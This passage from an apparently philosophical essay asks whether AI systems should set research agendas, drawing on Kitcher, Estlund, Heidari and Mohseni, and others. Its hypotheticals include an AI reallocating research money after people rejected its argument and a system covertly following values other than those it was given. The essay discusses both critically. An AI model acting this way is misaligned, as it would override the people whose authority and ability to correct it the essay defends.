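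Researchers' choices of topic also look cautious. Foster, Rzhetsky and Evans (2013), in *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies*, studied which chemicals and chemical relationships scientists chose to write about. Papers that explored new relationships were less common than papers on known ones. The papers on new relationships were more likely to be ignored, but also more likely to have a high impact. Their expected reward was higher, but not by enough to make up for the extra risk to the scientist.

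Caution therefore makes sense for a scientist with one career, but a whole field can spread the risk over thousands of projects and would gain from more risk-taking. *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science* (2019) argues that the way laboratory heads get hired and set up their groups may add to this caution by selecting against people who do high-risk, high-reward work.

*Conservative adventurers have more future academic impact* (2023) reports that scientists have tended to become more conservative in choosing topics over the past few decades. It also reports that few scientists adopt one particular pattern of moving between topics, although those who switched to it later received 34.1% more citations per paper. The switch may not have caused the increase, since scientists who change direction may differ in other ways from those who don't. Overall, these studies are stronger evidence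 that scientists are cautious than that they waste effort.

An AI system has no career to protect, so it could in principle take the risks that scientists avoid. But the agents in the alphaXiv project chose cautiously, so having no career doesn't guarantee that an AI system will take those risks.

Even if people choose badly, that alone doesn't mean AI should choose. Fang and colleagues suggest that reviewers could pick the top 20% of applications and the NIH could then fund some of these at random. *Research Funding: the Case for a Modified Lottery* (2016) makes a similar case, and New Zealand's Health Research Council has used a lottery for one of its grant programmes. If reviewers can't rank good applications because they are careless or biased, an AI system might do better. If they can't because research is unpredictable, the system will struggle too, and a lottery would be cheaper. So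 the case for letting an AI system choose depends much more on its own record than on reviewers' failures, and no system yet has the record that Schulz and colleagues imagine.

### An example with 100 projects

An invented example shows how much people would give up by keeping the choice if a system did have such a record. A fund has money for 100 projects on resistant infections, either in adult hospital patients (field A) or in newborn babies (field B). When people choose all the projects, they split the money equally and get five successes in each field.

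The AI system is better than people at picking projects. Its picks succeed 18% of the time in field A and 12% of the time in field B, where trials are harder to run. If the system also chooses how to divide the projects between fields, it puts all 100 in field A and gets 18 successes. If people insist on an equal split but let the system pick the projects within each field, the fund gets 15 successes, 9 in A and 6 in B.

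| Who decides | Successes in A | Successes in B | Total | Total if a success in B counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People choose the split and the projects | 5 | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| People choose an equal split, AI picks the projects | 9 | 6 | 15 | 21 |
| AI chooses the split and the projects | 18 | 0 | 18 | 18 |
| People put everything in B, AI picks the projects | 0 | 12 | 12 | 24 |

Handing everything to the system brings eight extra successes. Five come from picking better projects within each field, and the fund keeps these even if people decide how to divide the money. The other three depend on letting the system move money between fields. In this example, people would do better to use the system's picks even if they put everything in field B, because 12 successes are more than 10.

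How much people lose by keeping control depends on which decisions they keep. If they overrule the system's picks within a field, they lose most of the gain from letting it choose, and these are probably the decisions where they have the least reason to disagree with it.

The loss of three successes also depends on how the fund counts them. In the total of 18, a success in adults and a success in newborns have equal value, which is part of what is in dispute. If a success in B is worth one and a half times as much as a success in A, all three ways of dividing the system's picks total 18. If it is worth twice as much, the system's plan is the worst of the three, and human selection with an equal split, at 15, comes much closer to it.

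A supporter of delegation could reply that the fund should tell the system how much a success in B is worth, and the system could then put everything in B if the number was above one and a half. That would work, but the people who set the number would be choosing between the fields. For the system to decide without people, it would also have to set the number, and a record of producing successes does not show that it can.

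The example may also overstate the benefit of delegation, because it assumes that the hundredth project in field A is as promising as the first. In practice the system would probably pick the best projects first. If the second 50 in A succeeded only 14% of the time, putting all 100 projects in A would produce 16 successes, one more than the equal split.

Numbers like these would also be hard to establish. Suppose 10 of 100 projects chosen by people succeeded, and 18 of 100 chosen by the system did. If people and the system were equally good at choosing, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in ten. With 300 projects on each side and the same success rates, luck would be a much less likely explanation, but the fund would have to pay for 600 projects before it could conclude that the system chooses better.

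### Replies to the cost of delay

Heidari and Mohseni want people both to decide which questions matter, which they call human direction, and to understand the answers. They respond to the objection about lives, but most of their replies concern only understanding.

- **AI may propose candidates.** People do not have to think of the questions or the possible treatments themselves. This reply does bear on who chooses, because it means that people lose only when they turn down a better proposal or take too long to accept it.
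- **Doctors may use a treatment before anyone understands it.** If clinical trials show that it works, patients can have it while researchers look for the explanation. Doctors used general anaesthesia in this way for more than a century, and still use lithium in this way. This is a good answer to the fear that patients would have to wait for an explanation, but it does nothing for patients whose treatment no one looked for because people chose a different question.
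- **Using what no one understands has a cost of its own.** People become less able to foresee the consequences, object to them or correct them. This is a reason to understand the answer, whoever chose the question.
- **Humanity's survival may depend on keeping certain abilities.** People need to be able to rebuild, revise or replace the systems they depend on. This also concerns understanding and skill. An AI system could choose every research question and still leave people with these abilities, if it chose questions that kept them in practice.

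Heidari and Mohseni admit that a cost remains, because money spent on understanding results that already work can't be spent on finding new ones. But this too is a cost of understanding. The fund in the example loses three successes because people divided the money differently, and it would lose them even if everyone understood all the results perfectly.

### When the need is urgent

Heidari and Mohseni also allow an exception for cases where speed matters so much that researchers should skip understanding even during the research. For example, researchers might leave the experiments and their interpretation entirely to AI because a faster result would save many lives. They set four conditions: the stakes must be exceptional, the people affected or their legitimate representatives must decide on the exception democratically, the exception must be disclosed, and researchers must later give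 priority to understanding the results.

The exception removes only the requirement that people understand the AI's reasoning. Even in an emergency, people must still decide which questions matter. If a drug-resistant infection began to spread quickly, a legislature could let an AI system run the whole search for a drug without anyone following its reasoning. If the system then calculated that the money would save more lives if spent on malaria research, it could report this but not move the money itself.

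This may look inconsistent, since overruling the system could lead to as many deaths as waiting to understand it. One reason for the difference is that making the exception already requires someone to judge what matters, by deciding that the stakes are exceptional and that speed is worth the loss of understanding. Another is that choosing a question usually takes much less time than answering it, so suspending human choice would save less time than suspending the demand for understanding. This second reason addresses the harm from slow decisions, but not the harm when people quickly choose the worse question.

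It is also unclear what counts as exceptional. Resistant infections kill people every year without anyone declaring an emergency, and a patient who dies in an ordinary year loses as much as one who dies in an outbreak. An exception for every deadly disease would cover most medical research, while an exception for sudden disasters alone would leave out many of the deaths that make the objection so serious. Heidari and Mohseni leave this to the democratic decision. They argue that people will give up understanding for speed anyway, and that their procedure at least makes people do so openly.

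### The cost that remains

Heidari and Mohseni admit that human direction has its own drawbacks, because people's judgment can be biased, slow or captured by narrow interests. They do not want people to ignore better proposals. They think people should set the standards for judging what AI proposes, give reasons for what they accept and be open about what they overrule, but can delegate many routine choices.

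In the example, this would let the fund leave the choice of projects to the system and decide only the division between adults and newborns. The fund would still lose three successes by making that decision itself, which counts as a loss overall if it values the two fields equally. Heidari and Mohseni think a loss of this kind is worth accepting so that a society can decide together what to pursue.

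Being open about the decision would at least let people argue about whether the loss was justified. The fund would have to publish the system's plan next to its own and explain why it was giving up three expected successes. If its reason was that newborns matter more, adult patients could challenge that. If it had split the money equally only out of habit, it would have no good answer to them.

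## Whether judgments of importance can be handed over

The fund that divided its money between adults and newborns could not tell whether 18 successes were better than 15 until somebody decided how much a success in newborns was worth. Likewise, any claim that an AI system chooses better research topics has no meaning until someone decides what matters.

Suppose one system ranks questions about resistant infections by how many deaths the answers might prevent, and another ranks them by how much the answers would change biologists' theories. The two lists will differ, and neither system will have made a mistake. One list can be more accurate than the other only if there is a standard to compare them against, which might be what people want now, or what they would want after learning more and listening to one another. The philosopher Philip Kitcher developed the second idea in two books, *Science,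 Truth, and Democracy* (2001) and *Science in a Democratic Society* (2011).

### Significant truth and well-ordered science

Kitcher holds that science should aim at significant truth, not just any truth. Khosrowi explains significant truth as knowledge that meets people's intellectual and practical needs. A count of the floor tiles in every hospital in Norway would be true, but nobody needs it. According to Helen Longino's *Science and the Common Good* (2002), Kitcher's main break with his earlier work is giving up the idea of a single standard of significance and accepting that what counts as significant depends on the context.

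A question can also get its importance from other questions, and Kitcher draws these connections as "significance graphs". The researcher's question about a piece of DNA matters partly because the answer would help explain how resistance spreads, and that matters because resistant infections kill people. An AI system could be much better than people at judging the connections, such as whether this piece of DNA contributes much to the spread of resistance. But the chain has to end in something that people care about for its own sake, such as staying alive or understanding how life works.

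Kitcher does not want to leave the choice to scientists and their paymasters, or to follow whatever citizens happen to want before they know much about the options. His alternative is well-ordered science, in which the research agenda matches what ideal deliberators would choose. Dale Jamieson's review of the 2001 book, Issues in Science and Technology's *Science’s Social Responsibility*, sets out the procedure:

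1. People with different preferences revise them as they learn more, out of respect for what the others want, and try to reach a consensus.
2. They list the problems they would like research to address and give each a weight.
3. Impartial experts estimate the chances that research will deliver the results people want.
4. A disinterested arbitrator uses the weights and the chances to draw up several possible agendas.
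5. The deliberators vote on which agenda best reflects the wishes of the community.

The 2011 version is more demanding. The deliberators represent every perspective in the world, including those of people not yet born. Scientists teach them about the available lines of research, and each deliberator is committed to promoting what the others eventually come to want.

An AI system could take over from the experts in step 3 and the arbitrator in step 4. If AI were as capable as Heidari and Mohseni assume, it would do both jobs better than people. The judgments of importance come in steps 1, 2 and 5.

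### A deliberation that never takes place

No one has ever held a deliberation like this, and Kitcher himself writes that "any actual conversation of this type is impossible". Several critics have concluded that his ideal is too remote to guide policy. *Well-Ordered Science's Basic Problem* (Larroulet Philippi 2019) reports Kitcher's reply that the critics confuse the aim with the means of reaching it. The aim is an agenda that matches what the deliberators would conclude. Finding institutions that come close is a separate task, and Kitcher thinks that imitating the deliberation with a whole population would probably be a very bad way to do it, because real people deliberate imperfectly and discussion is expensive. But he argues that attempts to improve science are "leaps in the dark" without some idea of the aim.

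Kitcher also uses medical research to show how his ideal can give guidance. Medical research concentrates on treatments that mostly help well-off patients, and he thinks the ideal deliberators would reject this in favour of a fair-share principle. *Biomedical Research, Neglected Diseases, and Well-Ordered Science* (Reiss and Kitcher 2009) states the principle that each disease should receive research resources in proportion to the suffering it causes.

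Larroulet Philippi accepts the difference between aim and means but argues that the reply still fails, because nobody can know what the ideal deliberators would decide. Suppose the world has $100 million for research on two infections. Infection P causes three-quarters of the suffering, and progress against infection Q costs three times as much as progress against P. The fair-share principle gives P $75 million and Q $25 million. But the deliberators might think that every patient has an equal claim to researchers' efforts and give each infection $50 million. Or they might want both groups of patients to have the same prospect of a treatment and give P $25 million and Q $75 million. Kitcher's description of the deliberators doesn't show which of these divisions they would choose.

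Comparing fields is harder still. We can compare two diseases at least roughly by the suffering they cause, but no obvious measure exists for comparing health with education or cosmology. Larroulet Philippi also borrows the economist Amartya Sen's point that people can often recognise an improvement without knowing what perfection would look like. A government could see that it neglects the diseases of the poor and spend more on them without first deciding on the ideal agenda.

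This dispute matters for AI because Kitcher would accept any institution that produced roughly the deliberators' answers. An AI system could predict what they would decide and spend the money accordingly, without any person choosing a question. Kitcher's account therefore makes importance depend on people but does not, by itself, require people to do the choosing. But if Larroulet Philippi is right, no one could test such a system, because no one has the correct answers to compare with its predictions. Even an excellent record of picking questions that led to cures would be very little evidence that it could predict an ideal deliberation.

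Jamieson raises a related doubt in Issues in Science and Technology. He suspects Kitcher of blurring the difference between an agenda that is acceptable because the right process produced it and one that is acceptable because of what it contains. He imagines a policy that would bring enormous benefits to everyone except the very worst off, who would hardly notice their loss. Kitcher might dislike this policy, but Jamieson sees nothing to stop the ideal deliberators from adopting it. An AI system might be better than people at recognising good agendas if some are better whatever anyone decides, but it can only predict the result if the process is what makes an agenda acceptable.

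### When the values themselves change

In the preprint by Binz and colleagues, Botvinick and Gershman base their argument on the change in people's values over time. They argue that choosing a problem means judging whether it is interesting, significant and timely. Timeliness depends partly on whether researchers can study the problem with the means they have and within the ethical limits they accept. Both evidence and the attitudes of the period and culture shape these judgments. Botvinick and Gershman do not see the influence of these attitudes as a flaw that better methods would remove.

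Their examples are changes in what researchers study and how. Scientists no longer study homosexuality as a disorder or genetics from the standpoint of eugenics. They face growing restrictions on animal experiments, and Western climate scientists now pay attention to regions they used to neglect. New evidence may have contributed to these changes, but people also came to care about different things.

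Botvinick and Gershman conclude that aligning a system with the views people hold now is different from letting it govern how those views develop. If someone had built a powerful AI system in 1960, when psychiatry still classed homosexuality as a disorder, and aligned it with the profession's views, it would have rated studies of causes and cures as important and the question of whether there was anything to cure as unimportant. Most psychiatrists would have thought its choices excellent. But the system would also have held back the change in their views, without arguing for anything, because the studies that might have changed their minds would not have been funded.

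A more capable system might have foreseen that psychiatrists would change their minds, but a correct forecast does not show that a change is for the better. A system in 1900 might have correctly predicted that eugenics would gain support, and this would have been no reason to fund it early.

The system could have done more good by giving reasons. It might have pointed out that psychiatrists had mostly seen people who came to them for treatment and knew little about anyone else. If that had persuaded them ten years sooner, fewer people would have gone through treatments they did not need. It would be hard to justify ignoring a good argument just because a machine had produced it. Botvinick and Gershman do not object to this kind of help, since they expect AI systems to be useful partners in deliberation.

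The case is harder if the psychiatrists heard the argument and wrongly rejected it, and the system moved the money anyway. Botvinick and Gershman would still object, because they regard people as the moral agents and want key decisions to stay with someone accountable. In their view, people are accountable because they control their own actions and voluntarily submit to rules about them, and extending this to an AI system would mean treating it as a person. That is a reason to want a person behind each decision, but it does not show that the decision will be better, since people were in control both when eugenics spread and when they rejected it.

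The fact that importance depends on human values does not mean that people must be the ones to judge it. A friend sometimes chooses a better present for someone than that person would have chosen. A stronger reason for caution is that in 1960 few people could have told this system apart from one that was equally confident and mistaken. When a system has to persuade people, they can compare its reasons with the evidence, even if slowly and badly, but that check is lost if the system can move the money without persuading anyone.

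### Turning interest into something a computer can calculate

Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, are more optimistic about what machines can take over. Mario Krenn co-developed SciMuse, and Heather Champion is a philosopher. They want to turn curiosity, surprise, interest and other qualities of good scientists into objectives that a computer can calculate. These objectives should not be centred on humans, in the sense that one definition should apply equally to a person and a machine, but this does not mean that the machine should ignore what is good for people.

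They have some evidence that the approach can work. The philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks proposed that scientists can understand a phenomenon if they have a theory whose consequences they can recognise without exact calculations. This proposal helped Krenn and his colleagues develop Theseus, an algorithm that represents experiments in quantum optics as simplified graphs. Physicists could usually see from a graph why a design worked and could then adapt the idea to other experiments.

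Programmers have already made a simple version of curiosity. They reward an AI agent for trying actions whose results it cannot yet predict well. Agents given only this reward, and not the game's score, have learned to play many computer games.

For surprise, computer scientists commonly use two measures. Shannon's surprisal depends on how unlikely an observation *x* was:

surprisal = −log₂ *p*(*x*).

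Bayesian surprise depends on how much the observation changes beliefs. If *p*(*h*) is the probability of a hypothesis before the observation and *p*(*h* | *x*) is its probability afterwards, then, adding up over all the hypotheses,

Bayesian surprise = Σ *p*(*h* | *x*) log₂ [*p*(*h* | *x*) / *p*(*h*)].

Surprisal and Bayesian surprise can give very different results. If someone tosses a coin 20 times and is certain that it is fair, the exact sequence of heads and tails has a surprisal of 20 bits, because it was one of about a million equally likely sequences. Its Bayesian surprise is zero, because it teaches the person nothing about the coin.

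Bayesian surprise is probably the better guide to what a study would teach researchers, but a poor guide to how much the result matters. If doctors are 90% sure that a cheap antibiotic works in newborns and a trial makes them 99% sure, the Bayesian surprise is about 0.10 bits. A beetle study that raises biologists' confidence in a hypothesis about wing colour from 50% to 90% scores about 0.53 bits, five times as much. Yet the trial may convince hospitals to use the drug. A fund could correct for this by giving extra weight to results that save lives, but someone would have to choose the weight.

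The programmers of Chef Watson, an IBM project that Krenn and Champion cite as a precedent, faced this problem too. They wanted creative recipes, which they took to mean novel and useful ones. They calculated a dish's novelty as its Bayesian surprise relative to a large collection of existing recipes. They measured usefulness by estimating how pleasant the dish would be, partly from people's ratings. The method worked, in that chefs judged many of the recipes both novel and pleasant, but it needed information about what people liked.

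Interest has proved harder to define. Psychologists often describe it as a response to something new and complex that still seems possible to understand. Krenn and Champion admit that they cannot yet explain what makes an idea interesting, even with the SciMuse ratings.

If Krenn and Champion's programme succeeds, a system with a well-designed objective might find questions that people miss out of habit, and researchers could at least inspect the formula behind its choices. Krenn and Champion also see risks, including that artificial scientists may leave whole areas unexplored because of hidden biases in their design. They expect people to set "the grand directions" and allocate resources in the light of ethics and society's needs, even if artificial scientists become fully independent. This is closer to Botvinick and Gershman's position than the talk of objectives "not centred on humans"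 suggests.

### Setting the goals first

Many people would find a division of labour attractive in which people set the goals and AI finds the best questions for reaching them. This is roughly level 4 on King's scale.

Khosrowi calls this the "conditioning view", because the system's recommendations are conditional on the goals it receives. His most serious objection is that people often discover their goals while doing research. His example is machine learning, where researchers came to see problems of bias and fairness as the work progressed, which then changed what they studied.

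Suppose, for example, that a bank asks researchers for a program that predicts which borrowers will default on their loans. The researchers test it on two groups of 1,000 borrowers each. In both groups, the program flags 80% of the people who go on to default, and 80% of the people it flags do default. The program treats the groups alike by these two measures.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
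| Borrowers who default | 500 | 200 |
| Defaulters the program flags | 400 | 160 |
| Borrowers who repay | 500 | 800 |
| Repayers the program flags by mistake | 100 | 40 |
| Share of repayers flagged by mistake | 20% | 5% |

But a borrower in group A who would have repaid is four times as likely to be wrongly refused a loan as one in group B. Better programming cannot entirely remove the conflict, because if the groups default at different rates, a program that catches some defaulters and wrongly flags some repayers cannot be equal on all three measures at once. The researchers now have new questions, such as which measure of fairness should count for loans and whether the bank should use the program at all. The bank could not have included these questions in its original goal because it did not know that the measures would conflict. A system that took the goal as final would have kept proposing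 ways to make the predictions more accurate.

A supporter of the compromise could reply that people can revise the goals as they go, and that a good system would report the conflict to them. This reply is reasonable and saves much of the compromise, but it means that people cannot set the goals once and leave the rest to AI. They also depend on the system to notice which findings call for a new goal, which is itself a judgment of importance. For example, someone has to see that the 20% and the 5% might be unfair before those figures stand out from other statistics.

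Khosrowi has three further objections. A system may follow values other than the ones people gave it, and people may find this hard to detect. For example, an agency that asks for research questions aimed at reducing deaths may get questions about hospitals that keep good records, because the system works best where data are plentiful. Researchers may also skip the discussion of values and simply follow the recommendations, because this gets them publications and grants faster. Finally, it is unclear what kind of institution could stop them.

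His last objection is that existing systems do not represent values explicitly, so users cannot ask what a system would recommend under different values. He allows that Google's Co-Scientist may be a partial exception, because scientists can describe their problem to it in detail. Developers could probably fix the lack of explicit values much more easily than the other problems.

### Could a better system solve the problem?

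Khosrowi distinguishes two reasons for doubting that AI should decide what is significant. One is contingent on how good the systems are. They may be bad at working out people's values, because research papers seldom state the values behind them. A system that learns from past papers may also fail to anticipate a sharp change in what people want from science. If future systems overcame these problems, the worry would shrink.

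The other worry is one of principle. On one view, a discovery is significant because people played the right part in deciding that it is. If so, no improvement in AI would help. Even an opinion poll that predicts an election perfectly does not elect anyone. Khosrowi takes no position on whether this view is correct.

The view seems too strong as a claim about what makes a discovery significant. If an AI system found a cure for a resistant infection that nobody had asked it to study, patients would be right to think the discovery important. A defender could answer that people are still needed to make that judgment. But they could make it after seeing the result, so they would not need to choose the question.

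The view is more convincing as a claim about authority. Voters make someone the winner rather than guess who the rightful winner is. Choosing a research agenda may be similar, since it commits shared money and affects the lives of people who might have wanted something else. If so, an AI system that predicted the right agenda would still lack the authority to adopt it. This argument depends on whether taking part in the decision has value even when it doesn't change the outcome.

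## The value of taking part in decisions about one's own future

Suppose a country has to divide its money for research on resistant infections between hospitals and farms. If citizens and their representatives spent a year on hearings and debate, they would give 60% to hospitals and 40% to farms, and most would be content with that. An AI system works this out in an afternoon and pays out the same shares a year earlier. Has anyone lost anything by not taking part in the decision?

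As an objection to their own view, Heidari and Mohseni ask why people shouldn't let an AI choose the research questions if it understood human values perfectly. They grant the premise, which goes well beyond their usual assumption that AI is more competent than people. If the premise holds, no cures would be missed and nobody's priorities would be neglected by letting the AI choose. Anyone who still wants people to choose needs a reason that doesn't depend on getting a different result.

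There are three claims that someone might make about taking part, and they are easy to confuse:

- It produces better decisions, because people know things about their own lives and notice mistakes.
- It makes decisions legitimate, so that people who disagree with a decision still have a reason to accept it.
- It is valuable in itself, whatever people decide.

### Better decisions

In ordinary politics the first claim is often the easiest to defend. Farmers know which drugs they give their animals and nurses know which infections keep coming back, so a funder that never asks them will probably miss something. In the example, though, the system already has all the information they would have given.

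A year of hearings might still have some benefits. Farmers who attended would hear why hospitals want farms to use fewer antibiotics, and might then agree to a study on their land that they would otherwise have refused. *Estlund on Epistocracy*, a critique of the philosopher David Estlund, points out that the set of feasible options may depend on the procedure people use to choose. Holding hearings might therefore make some research possible that otherwise would not be. A good enough system would take this into account, but it would then have to recommend holding the hearings.

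Heidari and Mohseni add that human judgment provides a check on AI systems' proposals that is independent of those systems. This matters as long as nobody can confirm, without relying on AI, that the systems are reliable and pursue human ends. They concede that the check would matter less if people could verify this. Another of their reasons, collective self-determination, would matter as much as before, because it holds that people govern themselves only when they choose their aims together. The argument would then have to rest mainly on the claims about legitimacy and the intrinsic value of taking part.

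### Why knowing best does not make someone boss

Epistocracy is the view that the people who know best should rule. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) rejects it without denying that some people know better than others. He uses "authority" for the moral power to require or forbid actions by issuing commands. A state has "legitimacy", in his sense, if the process that produced its commands makes it permissible for the state to issue and enforce them. A state can have the power to jail people for not paying a tax and still lack both authority and legitimacy.

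Being right about what should be done does not settle who should be in charge. Estlund calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. His first example is a doctor. Patients sensibly defer to a doctor's expertise, but the doctor's right to operate on them comes mainly from their consent. Expertise alone doesn't give a government authority either, even though most citizens never consented to theirs.

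Estlund had already made the point the year before, in an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan. His contribution, Cato Unbound's *Expert/Boss Fallacy* (2006), compares the fallacy to reasoning "I'm right about what the law should be. Therefore I should rule." Caplan replied in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best" is a much more satisfactory answer than "because there are more of us". He has a point, since being in the majority also does little to qualify people to rule.

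Estlund holds that a justification for ruling people must be acceptable to every qualified point of view. Some views don't qualify, such as the belief that one's own race has a right to rule the others, but a view can be mistaken and still qualify. Even if the pope had a direct line to God's will, Estlund says, it would not follow that the state may coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine, because the atheists would be wrong but not crazy or vicious. Expertise likewise fails to justify rule, because reasonable people can doubt who the experts are.

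Estlund does not think fairness is enough to justify democracy. If it were, a country could replace elections with coin flips, which are cheap and treat citizens equally, since none of them can change the result. He thinks almost nobody would accept this, because people expect decisions made by vote to be at least somewhat intelligent.

Estlund compares democracy to a jury trial. A jailer who believes that a convicted prisoner is innocent still must not unlock the cell. The verdict binds the jailer even when it is mistaken, partly because trials tend to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. If verdicts were random, it would be hard to see why anyone should respect them. Similarly, someone whose taxes are somewhat higher than justice allows still has to pay them if a properly working democracy passed the tax law after open debate. Estlund accepts that some procedures may be more accurate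 than democracy, and claims only that democracy does better than chance and better than any other generally acceptable procedure.

In research, this gives a farmer grounds to object to the AI system even though it predicted the right shares. The farmer could reasonably doubt that the system accounts for what matters, even if it does.

However, the argument depends on such doubts, so it doesn't protect human choice in every case. If years of trials convinced every reasonable person that an AI system was better than researchers at picking which projects would succeed, Estlund's view would favor using the system for those choices, because he wants the most accurate of the acceptable procedures. It is much harder to imagine all reasonable people agreeing that a system had shown how much newborns matter compared with adults.

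*Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that the acceptability test does not block every form of rule by experts. The test may also rule out too much. Some reasonable people doubt that voters should be in charge, so a strict version of the test would leave nobody entitled to decide.

*Authority and Expertise* argues against rule by experts without using such a test, on the grounds that an expert's authority can be justified only by making up for the shortcomings of the person who obeys. That justification fails if obeying involves very similar problems. Someone who can't tell important research questions from trivial ones may have just as much trouble telling whether a system chooses important ones, so obeying the system would not help. The difficulty is smaller where the results are easy to see. For example, a person who could never have picked the right compound to test can still see that patients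 recovered.

Estlund's argument is also about the state. It clearly applies to a legislature's research budget, which comes from compulsory taxes. A charity that spends donations does not command anyone, so if its directors let an AI system choose which projects to fund, the argument gives outsiders little reason to complain, although donors might have one.

### An election whose result is known in advance

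Heidari and Mohseni start their reply to the objection about perfect knowledge from Kitcher's view that the people affected decide what counts as significant by deliberating together. On this view, values are not fixed facts that a system could discover. Even if an AI chose correctly, its choice would bypass the deliberation in which a community decides what it cares about.

Some writers compare people choosing research questions with citizens voting in an election. Even if an AI could predict the result with certainty, announcing the predicted winner would not replace the election, because the result gets its authority from citizens deliberating and voting.

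The analogy is good in some ways. If officials cancelled an election and installed the candidate whom the AI expected to win by 52% to 48%, the losing side would have a complaint, even though its candidate would have lost anyway. Its supporters would have had no chance to persuade anyone, and the new president would owe the office to whoever ran the AI. Farmers who had wanted more than 40% of the research money could make much the same complaint.

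The analogy also shows a problem with predicting the same people's choices repeatedly. Many voters read about the candidates because they are about to vote. If predictions replaced elections for 20 years, fewer of them would bother, and it would be increasingly unclear whether a perfect prediction should match the choices of people who had stopped thinking about politics or the choices they would have made if they had kept thinking about it. The same could happen with research. The system's first division of the money would draw on years of argument about hospitals and farms, but its tenth would have much less to draw on.

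But citizens rarely vote on research directly. They elect a legislature, which sets up an agency, which appoints reviewers, and each gets its authority from the step before. When the agency turns down a grant, it isn't overriding a public vote. So Heidari and Mohseni are comparing AI with a kind of decision that rarely takes place.

This matters because a legislature could also pass a law that gives the AI system the job of dividing the money. Citizens would then have decided, in the usual indirect way, to let it choose. The analogy shows that being right does not entitle a system to take over, but it leaves open whether voters have the power to appoint one.

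Whether people still govern themselves after appointing a system depends largely on whether they can change their minds. A legislature that reads the system's plan each year, can reject it and employs people who could draw up another is delegating much as it already does to agencies. If it has dismissed those people, its legal power to reject the plan is much less useful. Heidari and Mohseni, who would delegate many routine choices, point out that full deliberation requires a lot of resources and that communities already reserve it for important decisions. They include research priorities and the meaning of major findings among those decisions, and want people to keep real authority to reject what AI proposes.

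The comparison with an election is also much more convincing for dividing money between hospitals and farms than for picking projects within each. Votes determine who wins an election, but picking projects depends on facts that opinion can't change, such as whether a compound will kill a bacterium.

### People, or only scientists?

In their closing response in *How should the advancement of large language models affect the practice of science?*, Botvinick and Gershman defend something narrower than Heidari and Mohseni do. They use their argument about accountability to answer one claim by Schulz and colleagues, that a language model is more like a collaborator than a tool. In their main essay, they write that people should stay in the driver's seat, which seems closer to Heidari and Mohseni's position.

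They would find it unremarkable for an AI scientist to suggest a better way to fold proteins. Saying that "it would rather be studying some other problem" would be quite different, they write. They think treating such a system as a person would have undesirable consequences, and that AI should remain a tool however intelligent it becomes.

None of this is about people's say in their own future. Botvinick and Gershman want firm boundaries that keep the key decisions with "human scientists". A committee of 12 biologists could meet that condition by choosing every question about resistant infections without input from patients or farmers. Somebody could be blamed for a bad choice, but the public would have no more say than if a machine had made it. The response also allows the system that Schulz and colleagues have in mind, if it is only a tool that ranks topics well and scientists approve its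 list.

Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University who works on AI for science, argues in *Making AI Political* (2025) that ethical theory can't settle how AI should be used, because people do not agree on ethics and never will. Alignment research has produced clever ways to change how models behave, but it leaves open whom they should be aligned to. He thinks principles for AI's use and alignment should go to a democratic vote. He is writing about AI policy in general, but a system that sets research priorities raises the same problem, because it has to favour some people's priorities over others'.

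### Equality and who controls the system

Some philosophers who defend democracy would not justify it by collective self-determination. Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, denies that democracy is justified by giving people what they want, making them self-governing or offering them valuable civic activity. If he is right, much of the supposed loss when an AI predicts people's wishes perfectly would disappear.

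Kolodny bases the case on social equality instead. In *The Pecking Order* (2023), he argues that familiar ideas about democracy, the rule of law and corruption make sense only if people have claims against inferiority, meaning that nobody should stand above or below anyone else. On this view, a vote matters because everybody has an equal part in it, even if no single ballot makes a difference.

The implications for AI depend on who controls the system. If a company owns it and can adjust how it ranks questions, the people who run the company have power over everyone whose illness might go unstudied. Togelius has a related worry about concentration of power, because a handful of companies in the United States and China develop the most powerful models. He suggests that governments might require publicly funded activities to use only open models that independent organisations have examined.

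If the system were open to inspection, gave everybody's wishes equal weight and ran on public computers that no official could secretly adjust, it would be hard to say who stood above whom. The machine wouldn't be a higher-ranking member of society, and people would be equal to one another in having no say. The equality argument is therefore strong against private control of the research agenda but much weaker against such a system, if one could exist. In practice, somebody would have to maintain it and decide when to replace it.

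The same argument counts against letting a small group of officials or senior scientists decide for everyone else. Anyone who uses it to defend current arrangements must therefore also want to change them.

*Democracy and Social Equality* argues that any connection between unequal political power and social inequality is contingent. A magistrate, for example, can fine her neighbour without being his social superior when they meet at the shops. If that is right, an agency or an AI system could decide what to study without making anybody socially inferior.

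### Would people pay to keep the choice?

The remaining claim, that taking part is valuable in itself, is plausible for personal decisions. Suppose a grandmother correctly predicts what name the parents will choose for their baby, and registers it while they are asleep. The parents have the name they wanted, but they would be right to be angry, because the decision was theirs and they wanted to make it themselves.

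Economists can test whether people value control by measuring how much they will give up for it, an amount called the control premium. Suppose a participant can win $10 by betting either on her own answer to a quiz question or on an AI system's answer. She knows that she is right 70% of the time and the system is right 80% of the time, so betting on herself is worth $7 on average and betting on the system is worth $8. If she bets on herself, she gives up an average of $1, or 12.5% of the $8, to keep control.

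The calculation is wrong if her beliefs are different. If she thinks she is right 85% of the time, betting on herself looks more profitable, so she is overconfident rather than paying for control. To measure the premium, an experimenter has to find out what she believes as well as what she chooses.

*Choose Your Agent* (2026) studied this kind of choice in negotiations between several people, who could have an AI advise them or act for them. Those who preferred the adviser mostly said they wanted to keep full control, even though using an adviser took more thought. Those who preferred the delegate liked having less to think about. The researchers call the first group's preference a control premium and suggest that handing everything over may reduce people's sense of autonomy, but they came up with this explanation afterwards and had not measured participants' need for autonomy. Some participants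 refused the AI altogether, and one said "I don't trust AI bots", which is a concern about the AI's quality or honesty.

People are also willing to pay to give up control. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked what people would pay for AI agents to take over everyday and work tasks. The median monthly amount was $8.99 for workplace and professional support, $5 for medicine and physical health, and $2 for mental health and emotional support. Low figures don't necessarily mean that people want to keep a task, since they may doubt that the service is any good. People who trusted AI more had about 50% higher odds of being willing to pay a monthly fee, but among those willing to pay, trust did not predict the amount.

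Together these two studies suggest that people's wish for control varies with the task and with how much they trust AI. Neither covered research priorities. Someone might want to run her own negotiation but be glad not to have to think about antibiotic research.

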